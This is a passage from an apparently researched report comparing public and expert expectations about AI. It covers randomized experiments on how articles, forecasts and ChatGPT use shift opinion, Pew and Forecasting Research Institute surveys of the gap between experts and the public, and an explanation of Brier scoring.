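| Carla | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| David | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | +1 |

The average treatment effect is the average of the last column, which is one point here. A real team can't calculate it this way, because nobody can both read the article and not read it. The team has to compare people who read the article with people who didn't.

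If people choose whether to read the article, its readers may be Ben and David, who already worry most. Their average would be 7, compared with 2.5 for Anna and Carla, so the article would seem to add 4.5 points. The Danish health panel had the same problem, because the people who later used ChatGPT were already more positive about AI before it came out.

Drawing lots avoids this bias. The six ways to pick two readers out of four produce differences ranging from −2.5 to 4.5 points, with an average of exactly one point. With so few people, a single draw can still be badly off. With hundreds in each group, unlucky draws matter much less, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance alone would plausibly produce. Any larger difference is called statistically significant.

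The article reassured David, but the average treatment effect doesn't show that. An average near zero, like a steady survey total, can result from people's views shifting in opposite directions.

### Telling people when the jobs will go

If people outside the field expect slower progress because they don't know what experts predict, then telling them should change their expectations. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with 2,440 American adults in March 2024 (described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI and robotics to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how much they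 worried about this and which government policies they supported.

People who read a forecast expected automation only slightly sooner, and their support for a universal basic income, job retraining and limits on automation hardly changed. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, readers were modestly more concerned about unemployment caused by technology. But the nearer dates generally caused no more concern than the distant one, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Taken separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss.

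Menon and Zhang suggest that a forecast of 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This is plausible, since a nurse who read in March 2024 that AI might replace her by 2026 could look around her ward and doubt it. Such doubt would also explain why people's expected dates moved so little. But Menon and Zhang acknowledge that the experiment didn't test how credible people found the forecasts.

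Disbelief explains the weak response to 2026, but not why a believable date 36 years away would make people worry about their jobs, since a 40-year-old respondent would be 76 by then. Chance may be the simpler explanation. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a small effect common to all three forecasts could easily be statistically significant in one group but not in the others. The combined result is therefore more reliable than the differences between the dates.

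In earlier studies by Zhang, too, learning about the risks of automation changed people's factual beliefs but not the policies they supported. In a Spanish experiment, such information did not increase support for compensating workers, though it did make people more favourable to slowing technological change. A paragraph about AI may not be enough to change people's views on welfare and taxes, which are much older than ChatGPT. This could explain why opinions on AI policy might not shift easily even though few people have a party line to defend, as Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

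### Half an hour with ChatGPT

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had people use ChatGPT instead of giving them a forecast to take on trust. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age British adults three tasks like those many people do at work: improving a rude, badly spelled email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts about a universal basic income was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage adapted from a law school admission test. They encouraged 504 of the participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The survey typically took 28 minutes.

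Haslberger and his co-authors expected that seeing ChatGPT do such work would make people fear for their jobs and turn against AI. The table shows how many people in the group without ChatGPT agreed with each statement and how much the other group differed.

| Statement | Agreed without ChatGPT | Difference with ChatGPT (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI or other technology will replace my job within five years | 19.1% | −2.7 (not significant) |
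| I will lose my job because my technological skills aren't good enough | 9.2% | +0.2 (not significant) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 |

For the first statement, the margin of error runs from a fall of about seven points to a rise of two, so the experiment rules out a large increase in fear of replacement but not a small one. For the second statement, the share of women who feared losing out to someone with better skills fell from 13% to 7%, while the share of men rose from 8% to 10%. Because so few people were worried to begin with, this difference between women and men needs to be confirmed in a larger sample.

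People who had used ChatGPT also placed themselves slightly further left politically and were more in favour of government-funded training, by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Haslberger and colleagues argue that users felt safe themselves but became concerned for others. This doesn't fit very well with participants' answers to an open question about AI and the labour market, in which users wrote slightly less about job losses and the need to help workers, and slightly more about what AI still can't do. Users may have supported training because they had just seen how useful it would be to know how to use ChatGPT.

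All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, because the researchers couldn't build the chatbot into the survey. The polling company YouGov had asked 34,211 people that spring, and only 5,350 had an account. About two-thirds of the final sample were men, and nearly four-fifths had degrees. Most were not enthusiasts, though, since 23% said they never used their account and only 30% used it at least weekly. People with no interest in AI might have reacted differently, and novices might have been more impressed.

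The workplace has also changed since then. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* notes that ChatGPT was still new to most workplaces in mid-2023, and that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely. The email task couldn't teach people what they learn when their company replaces a colleague with software.

### From one answer to the next

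The British participants drew broad conclusions from a few small tasks. Their agreement that AI threatens humanity fell more than their agreement with any other statement, although correcting an email reveals almost nothing about that threat. Marta, the bookkeeper, generalised in the opposite direction, deciding that chat assistants were useless because of one invented tax rule.

Such inferences work fairly well for people. Someone who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly add two fractions, and an accountant who gets a basic tax rule wrong probably shouldn't be trusted with a complicated return. These inferences are less reliable for language models, because the same model may draft a good contract and miscount the letters in a word.

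In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan showed people a question that a person or a model had answered rightly or wrongly, and asked whether the same person or model would get a different question right. Across almost 19,000 such judgements, covering 79 kinds of task, people generalised in consistent, predictable ways, but the models' performance often didn't match their expectations. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its good answers had led them to trust it with questions it then got wrong.

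First-hand experience can therefore create an awareness gap in either direction, leading people to overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. Someone impressed by a model's poem may trust it on medical doses, while someone who sees it make a silly mistake may overlook what it does well. These impressions can also become outdated. A model's successor may not make the same mistake, but Marta never tried one.

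### Expert ratings for Danish workers

Information about specific tasks might correct such errors better than a general forecast. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this between November 2023 and January 2024 in a survey completed by roughly 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. Each worker judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average colleague needed for each of six tasks typical of their occupation, without loss of quality. A randomly chosen group then saw expert ratings next to their own, with a short explanation of each. The others saw only a summary of their own answers.

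The "expert" ratings came from a GPT model that followed a published method. Humlum and Vestergaard then rated all 66 tasks themselves, agreed with the model on every one, and checked the results with industry and technology specialists in Denmark.

Everyone then made the same kind of judgement about their own work. The researchers measured the effect of seeing the experts' ratings by comparing how closely each group's final answers followed their initial disagreement with the experts. Seeing the ratings closed 14.9% of the gap between workers and experts. If a worker thought ChatGPT could halve the time for one task out of six and the experts said four, her estimate would rise by less than half a task.

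The shift may have been small even if workers trusted the ratings, because the experts had rated the average worker, while the final question was about the respondent. A lawyer could accept that ChatGPT saves most lawyers time and still think she writes faster without it. When workers expected to gain less than their colleagues, they mainly cited their own expertise and worries about mistakes. There was also some sign of distrust, since the ratings slightly lowered people's estimates overall, apart from closing the gap. Humlum and Vestergaard think this could mean that workers consider technology experts too optimistic. Menon and Zhang's explanation for the weak effect of near dates depends on the same kind of doubt.

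Two weeks later, between 55% and 85% of the change in beliefs remained. Women's beliefs had initially moved by 22% of the gap, compared with 9% for men, but the women's shift had shrunk to 8% by the follow-up. Women had also been less certain of their original answers, though this explained only a small part of the difference.

The new beliefs had almost no effect on what people did. Workers who saw the ratings were no more likely to have used ChatGPT in the following two weeks. More than half of the workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time for a task still didn't intend to use it for that task. The most common reasons were a need for training (43%) and restrictions by employers (35%). Fewer than 10% feared becoming dependent on the technology or losing their job to it. More than half of the participants asked for an information sheet on using ChatGPT in their work, but only 18% clicked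 on it.

A worker who never uses ChatGPT may have an accurate idea of what it can do but work for an employer that has blocked it.

### What an article says and how it says it

Critics of AI coverage object both to its alarming content and to descriptions of software as if it were a person. Experiments suggest that the content affects readers' beliefs more, at least immediately after reading.

In May 2024, researchers gave some American adults a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care and education. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The favourable article raised people's expectations of AI's effects on these areas by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and the critical one lowered them by 0.8 points. The critical article also increased support for federal regulation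 by 0.2 points, while the favourable one did not reduce it.

The effects are large for such a short text, but the survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, and the control group had no article to skip. The people left in the two reading groups may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI than those in the control group. This can't easily explain why the two articles moved people in opposite directions, but it makes the size of the effects less certain. An earlier experiment that used a single favourable or critical sentence, with a picture, found much smaller effects. Support for developing AI was 59% after the favourable sentence, 55% after the critical one and 58% with neither.

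In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch. They made two versions of each article, with the same content but different wording. One version of a passage said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Between January and May 2026, Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of one version.

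The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit an effect versus no effect. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other, how well AI would compare with human teachers. The measures covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

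Another 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society as much less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers didn't change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about loss of human control changed, though this is a central theme of such warnings.

This part of the study only compared readers' answers before and after, not with those of a control group. Some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers were looking for, or because they had spent half an hour thinking about AI. The questions on safety testing also differed between the two rounds, so the second set may have prompted more doubt. The question on society was the same both times, which makes the change in those answers more convincing. A stronger analysis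 would have subtracted the change among people who read the neutral articles.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding on wording. In November 2024, the researchers showed Americans without specialist knowledge a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, while a control group watched no video. The 470 people in the analysis then rated how far the models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The result held in a second study of 604 people nine months later.

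The difference probably arose because the companion video presented language models as potential social partners with intentions of their own, while Hou and colleagues' human-like articles only used words like "think" in an otherwise ordinary explanation of the technology. Hearing that a program can be a friend gives people new information about what it supposedly is, whereas most readers have seen "the computer thinks" many times.

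The machine and tool videos changed how people felt about language models and how much they trusted them, but didn't change beliefs about the models' mental capacities. In the second study, the machine video also made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. This benefit is modest but practical, since people can spot a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject.

If these results also apply to ordinary news, the increase in warnings after ChatGPT's release could have changed opinions more than the increase in human-like language. The Dutch panel found no effect of the news's tone on opinions of ChatGPT, but its participants read a mix of articles over several months.

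### One treatment and several years

In these experiments, people's general feelings about AI were the easiest to change. Reading a critical article or using ChatGPT for half an hour changed whether people thought AI was good for society. Beliefs about their own lives were harder to change. British participants didn't become more afraid for their jobs, and Danish workers moved only slightly closer to the experts' views about the workers' own tasks. Perhaps new information has less effect on these beliefs because people already know far more about their own jobs than about society. The evaluation gap looks easier to change quickly than the speed gap, though only Menon and Zhang directly tried to change the dates people predicted.

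Changes in belief that come easily may not last. Most teams questioned people within minutes of the treatment, and only Humlum and Vestergaard questioned the same people again later. If the change they found kept fading at the rate of the first two weeks, at most about 12% of it would be left after six months. It may well fade more slowly after the first two weeks, but a single follow-up isn't enough to tell.

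The British result also fits poorly with trends outside the experiment. If using ChatGPT makes people less afraid of AI, concern should have fallen as hundreds of millions of people began to use it, but American adults' concern has hardly changed since 2023. The reassurance may wear off, or alarming news may cancel it out. Using a chatbot by choice at home may also affect people differently from doing a task that a researcher picked because the chatbot does it well.

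An experiment measures the effect of one more article or encounter on people who have already had many. By March 2024, Menon and Zhang's control group had been through sixteen months of news about ChatGPT, and some of them had probably read predictions similar to those in the experiment. The small effects in Menon and Zhang's study therefore don't show that expert forecasts never influenced the public. A forecast may have mattered a great deal to someone who first encountered the idea in December 2022, but researchers can no longer find many people who are new to it.

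Real exposure is also social. People hear about AI from colleagues, see their employer buy it and argue about it with their children, and each of these can reinforce or undo the effect of what they read. Random assignment separates a treatment from these influences, which makes the result trustworthy but the experiment unlike ordinary life.

None of these experiments tested the overnight-success story. A researcher could give one group a short history of GPT-2, GPT-3 and InstructGPT and another only an account of ChatGPT's launch, then ask both how suddenly AI had improved and what they expected next. That would show whether believing AI arrived suddenly changes people's forecasts, as critics of the story tend to assume.

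## What experts and the public answer to the same questions

Asking experts and the public the same questions can separate the gap in how they judge AI (the evaluation gap) from the gap in how fast they expect it to advance (the speed gap). People who write about AI often merge the two, as if anyone who likes AI less must also expect less from it. Pew has asked both groups whether AI will do good. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked them when particular advances will come.

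### Good or bad for the country

Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and the end of October. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The table gives the corresponding percentages for particular parts of American life.

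| Area | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73 | 23 | 50 |
| The economy | 69 | 21 | 48 |
| Medical care | 84 | 44 | 40 |
| School education | 61 | 24 | 37 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48 | 20 | 28 |
| News | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Elections | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Most of the public did not expect AI's overall effect to be negative. While 35% did, about a third expected an equal mix of good and bad, and 16% weren't sure. Among the experts, 15% expected a negative effect.

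The largest gap is on a question about how people do their jobs. Pew asked separately about the number of jobs, and 39% of the experts expected fewer while 19% expected more. Among the public, 64% expected fewer and 5% expected more. Taken together, the experts' answers to the two questions mean that at least 12% of them expected AI both to improve the way people work and to leave fewer jobs. They may have been thinking about the people who stay employed, whereas worried members of the public had job losses in mind.

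Neither group expected AI to do much good for elections or the news, and more experts (61%) than members of the public (50%) thought it would harm elections. Similar shares of experts (about 57%) and the public (about 55%) wanted more control over AI's role in their own lives. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

Experts were optimistic about AI's effects on work and medicine, but more than half of them, like more than half of the public, had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence, compared with 39% of those who worked for a company.

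### How Pew chose its experts

No register of AI experts exists, so Pew listed everyone who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences included large research meetings such as NeurIPS, trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit, and meetings on ethics and fairness. Pew found 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States, and about 12% of them completed the survey. Pew didn't weight their answers, because nobody knows what a representative group of AI experts would look like.

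This method selects people who have made AI their career, and few people spend years on a technology they expect to do harm unless they study that harm. The ethics conferences brought in some people who do. The method also favors academics. Two-thirds of the experts worked at a university, 40% were students, and 68% had been in the field for less than ten years. The method would count a doctoral student with one conference paper as an expert but exclude an engineer who had spent a decade building frontier models without publishing or presenting in those two years. A survey with more company staff would probably have found a slightly larger gap between experts and the public, since 63% of the experts at private companies expected a positive effect, compared with 55% at universities.

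Three-quarters of the experts were men, and 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. If half of the experts had been women, about 50% of all the experts would have expected a positive effect, still almost three times the public's 17%. Half of the experts were Asian, and in Pew's public survey Asian adults were the most positive racial or ethnic group, but only 31% of those adults expected a positive effect. The experts' demographics can therefore explain some of the evaluation gap, but probably not most of it.

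Experience with chatbots may explain more of the gap. Nearly all the experts had used one, compared with a third of the public. But even among users, 61% of the experts found chatbots extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of the public. Experts may know better how to get useful answers, or their work may suit chatbots better.

The experts also thought the public interacted with AI more often than the public reported. About 79% of experts thought that people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or almost constantly, but 27% of adults said they did. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Wiblin in September 2025 that people don't always know when they are interacting with AI. Someone who follows a recommendation or uses a navigation app may not count it, while an expert would. The public may therefore have underestimated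 its contact with AI, though the experts may also have forgotten how little of that contact involves a chatbot.

Insiders would also be wrong to assume that most outsiders dismiss AI as hype. In another Pew question that Yam described, 21% of Americans said people make AI a bigger deal than it really is, while 36% said they make it a smaller deal.

### The same figures in 2026

The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual collection of statistics, repeats Pew's comparison. The figures for jobs, the economy and medical care still date from 2024. They alone can't show that the gap is growing, because that would require an earlier or later survey of experts, and the index has only Pew's.

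The index also contains an error that exaggerates the gap between how fast experts and the public expect AI to spread. According to its list of highlights, experts expect generative AI to assist with 80% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The chapter itself gives the experts' forecast as 18%, the same figure the Forecasting Research Institute published.

Pew found the gap between how experts and the public evaluate AI in the United States, and people in some other countries are much more favourable to AI. In a 2025 survey of 30 countries that Stanford HAI cites, 59% of respondents said products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. People in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore were more excited than nervous. If experts in those countries think much as American experts do, the gap there could be small.

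Even within the United States, the size of the gap between experts and the public depends on which members of the public answer. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question similar to Pew's about AI's effect on the country over the next 20 years. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of expert respondents and 42.0% of public respondents expected a positive effect, a gap of about 16 points compared with Pew's 39.

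The experts' answers in the two surveys were nearly identical, so almost all of the difference comes from the public. A likely explanation is how the institute recruited its public sample. It drew mainly on especially engaged participants in earlier research, and although it weighted them to match the national population, weighting can't easily correct for that engagement. The answer options may also have mattered, because a third of Pew's public had chosen an equal mix of good and bad. Americans are unlikely to have warmed to AI that much in under two years, since Pew's measure of concern hardly moved over that time.

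The institute also asked superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. About 70% of them expected a positive effect, a larger share than among the experts. The panel had only about 60 superforecasters, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, most superforecasters presumably don't earn their living from AI, which makes it harder to attribute the experts' optimism to self-interest alone.

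### Close forecasts for 2026, distant ones for the 2030s

The same panel provides the best evidence on the speed gap. When it began in June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Their answers can be compared with those of the superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. A 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions about AI, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced that result to a spreadsheet error.

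Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time. The longest for any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. All three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026, with superforecasters predicting 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 and the public 3. But when asked what year AI would manage eight-hour tasks, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

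The answers for 2026 agree partly because everyone started from the same measured value and was forecasting only eight months ahead. METR also published a new result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, so people who answered in the last few days could have looked up much of the answer.

The small differences in pace grow over time, but far too slowly to explain the gap. The middle columns of the table show the doubling time implied by each group's forecast for 2026 and when the horizon would reach eight hours at that pace.

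| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Eight hours at that pace | Eight hours as forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | December 2027 | 2037 |

If every group had extended its own forecast, the public would have been three months behind the experts instead of seven years. Most of the speed gap must therefore come from what people expect after 2026. From then on, the horizon would have to double only about every three years to fit both of the experts' answers, and less than once every seven years to fit the public's.

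The institute's figures can't show whether members of the public expect AI progress to slow for reasons they have thought through or are just guessing. The median answers to the two questions may come from different people, and few respondents are likely to have calculated a doubling time. Someone who doesn't follow METR can guess a number a little above today's for the end of the year. Asked when the measure will reach eight hours, the same person has to judge how far off that is, and may just pick a date about ten years away. An expert who knows how quickly the measure has been growing is less likely to do that.

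### How general the speed gap is

The public's forecasts were also slower on most of the questions in the panel's first three surveys, in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons, about the same in 9% and more in 21%. (Stanford HAI applies the 71% only to cases where the groups disagreed, for which the correct figure would be about 77%.)

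The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The public expected 12%. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of work hours by 2030, up from about 4%, while the public expected 10%. But the public expected AI to use more of the country's electricity than experts did.

The two groups' forecasts overlap more than these medians suggest. A randomly chosen expert predicts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only 16% more often than chance would predict. The experts also disagreed widely about what share of 2040 revenue from newly approved drugs would come from drugs discovered by AI. A quarter expected at least 50%, and another quarter expected 10% or less. The public's median of 15% was well within the experts' range.

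Superforecasters, who have good forecasting records but no particular background in AI, were closer to the experts than the public was. Where they disagreed with the experts in 2025, they usually expected less progress. They predicted that self-driving cars would provide only 8% of ride-hailing trips, a lower share than the public predicted. By spring 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did, and their median date for AGI was also slightly earlier, so they had apparently changed their minds more than the experts had.

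The institute asked one question in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, and the answers are better evidence of a growing gap than the AI Index. The question was how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average for experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and for superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The public's gap with experts therefore grew by 0.13 of a level, while its gap with superforecasters doubled. The scale measures importance, so these answers don't show whether the groups also moved apart on whether AI will be good.

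### Company leaders and the median expert

The experts' expectations are modest compared with those of the people who run AI companies. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI systems would be better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Altman said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

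In spring 2026 the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, as judged by most panel members. If it did, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050. After including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, a rough interpolation between the institute's figures gives a 50% chance of AGI by the late 2050s. That is decades later than Amodei and Altman predicted.

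Part of that gap comes from different definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a system on the market that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. This standard is so demanding that a company leader could announce AGI long before any system met it.

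They also disagreed about jobs, which are easier to define. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% implied by the existing trend. Amodei had said in May 2025 that AI could raise overall unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He was describing a possibility rather than making a forecast, but an expert who expected that much unemployment would probably not predict growth in white-collar jobs.

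Company leaders know about unreleased models, which may justify their earlier dates, but they also raise money on the promise of those models, which is a reason to trust those dates less. The institute also chose the statements, and not all of them fit its summary that the leaders expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a range of five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035.

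The panel's industry members did not predict faster progress than its economists, which suggests that company leaders' views are not typical of their industry. The forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to show whether the staff of those companies agree with their leaders.

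### A disputed figure about rapid progress

One quotable result from the panel was wrong when the institute first published it in 2025. The institute said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. It had asked the panel to compare this scenario with a "moderate" and a "slow" one.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a forum post from November 2025, objected that even the panel's slow scenario required a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected almost no progress had no scenario to choose, and seeing so much progress in the slow scenario might have led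 others to raise their expectations.

One of the panel's organizers replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. He answered the complaint about the missing option better than the worry that the examples influenced people. Checking for that influence would require a test with different scenarios.

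The critic later found a clearer error. The institute had asked experts what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, then reported that percentage as the scenario's probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the vote is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 10 = 17%, well above the 10% chance she gives the scenario.

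The institute asked this indirect question because it can count votes in 2030 and score everyone's forecasts, while nobody can objectively score an opinion about whether progress was rapid. In December 2025 it corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's forum post announcing the panel, notes the same correction to that post, but another online copy still has the old wording.

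The error doesn't affect the forecasts about METR's tests or self-driving cars, which don't depend on how the panel votes. The 2026 question about AGI does depend on a future vote, but it asked for the probability that a majority would agree, so the institute could properly report the answer as a probability.

### The same date for AI that feels

Researchers and the public don't always differ about dates. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined this as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including feelings such as pleasure and pain.

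Researchers and the public both gave 2050 as the median date for a 50% chance. Half of the respondents were instead given dates and asked for probabilities, and the two groups' answers were again similar. The median for 2034 was 25% among researchers and 30% among the public, and the median for 2100 was 70% among researchers and 60% among the public.

People who gave a date couldn't answer "never", which may have made their dates too early. The two groups differed when Dreksler and colleagues asked separately about that possibility. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, while the median member of the public gave 25%. The public also gave a higher chance that AI with subjective experience already existed, 5% compared with 1% among researchers.

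Researchers may have no advantage in judging whether AI can have subjective experience, because nothing in their work measures it. They can extrapolate from test scores to forecast how well a model will write software, but they have no such scores for whether it can feel pain. Pew asked a related question, whether AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years, and 40% of the public thought this likely, while 48% of the experts thought it unlikely. Decades of films about thinking machines may well have made the idea seem plausible to the public. Yam told Wiblin that many people mentioned films such as *Terminator* when they described the risks of AI.

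The public and the researchers expected AI with subjective experience at about the same time, but they differed on whether it should be built and how soon it should be regulated. About 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of the researchers. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate them immediately, while the researchers were evenly split.

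The public sometimes expects more from AI than experts do. In Pew's surveys, 43% of the public and 31% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for teachers, while 33% of the public and 62% of the experts expected this for truck drivers. Most people have met more teachers than truck drivers, and they may have been thinking of pupils who already use chatbots for homework. Experts may have paid more attention to progress in self-driving vehicles.

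### Swedish expectations

Fewer surveys ask people outside the United States for dates. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedish adults between June and October 2024 whether and when AI would bring about each of six developments. They had invited a random sample of 4,046 people. The table gives percentages of those who answered each question.

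| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57 | 25 | 17 |
| A major increase in unemployment | 28 | 13 | 59 |
| A major deterioration of democracy | 28 | 11 | 61 |
| A major improvement in living standards | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10 | 25 | 66 |
| Computers or robots doing every type of job as well as people | 13 | 15 | 72 |

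Nearly three-quarters of the Swedes didn't think AI would ever do every type of job as well as people. Of those who did, about 70% gave a date within 15 years. More than one in ten of all the Swedes expected it within a decade, whereas the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. An average Swedish date would describe neither the people who expected it soon nor the majority who answered "never".

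Fors Connolly and colleagues didn't survey Swedish experts, so their results can't measure a speed gap in Sweden. The form of the question also exaggerates doubt. Respondents could only say that AI would or would not do something, so someone who saw a 40% chance had little choice but to say it wouldn't. Asking about every type of job probably added to the doubt, as asking about occupations did in the AI Impacts surveys.

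The Swedish survey also shows that people's judgement of AI and when they expect it to advance can depend on different things. People with higher education were more likely to expect benefits and little harm, but education had no significant relationship with when people expected any of the six developments. Those who said they knew more about AI expected uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later than others did, but their dates for the other five developments were not significantly different.

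## Whose expectations have matched events

Insiders generally expect faster AI progress than outsiders do, but that doesn't make them right. Some of their forecasts can now be checked against events. Experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI progress, while the best-known predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated it.

### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance isn't necessarily wrong if it doesn't happen. Researchers therefore score the probability itself, often with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

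For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Treating each group as a single forecaster gives these Brier scores:

- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95
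- Experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

Both scores are very poor, but if AI had missed gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, both nearly perfect. Events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve, so a forecaster's average over many questions is much more informative than any single score.

People also get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance, and believes it, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she claims to be certain instead, her expected score worsens to 0.30. Company leaders seldom state a probability, which makes their predictions hard to score.

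Forecasters' scores are directly comparable only when they have answered the same questions. ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting, compares AI systems with superforecasters who answered different questions in 2024, so it adjusts the scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in how they compare with AI, warns in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that each adjustment adds uncertainty.

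### Forecasts from just before ChatGPT

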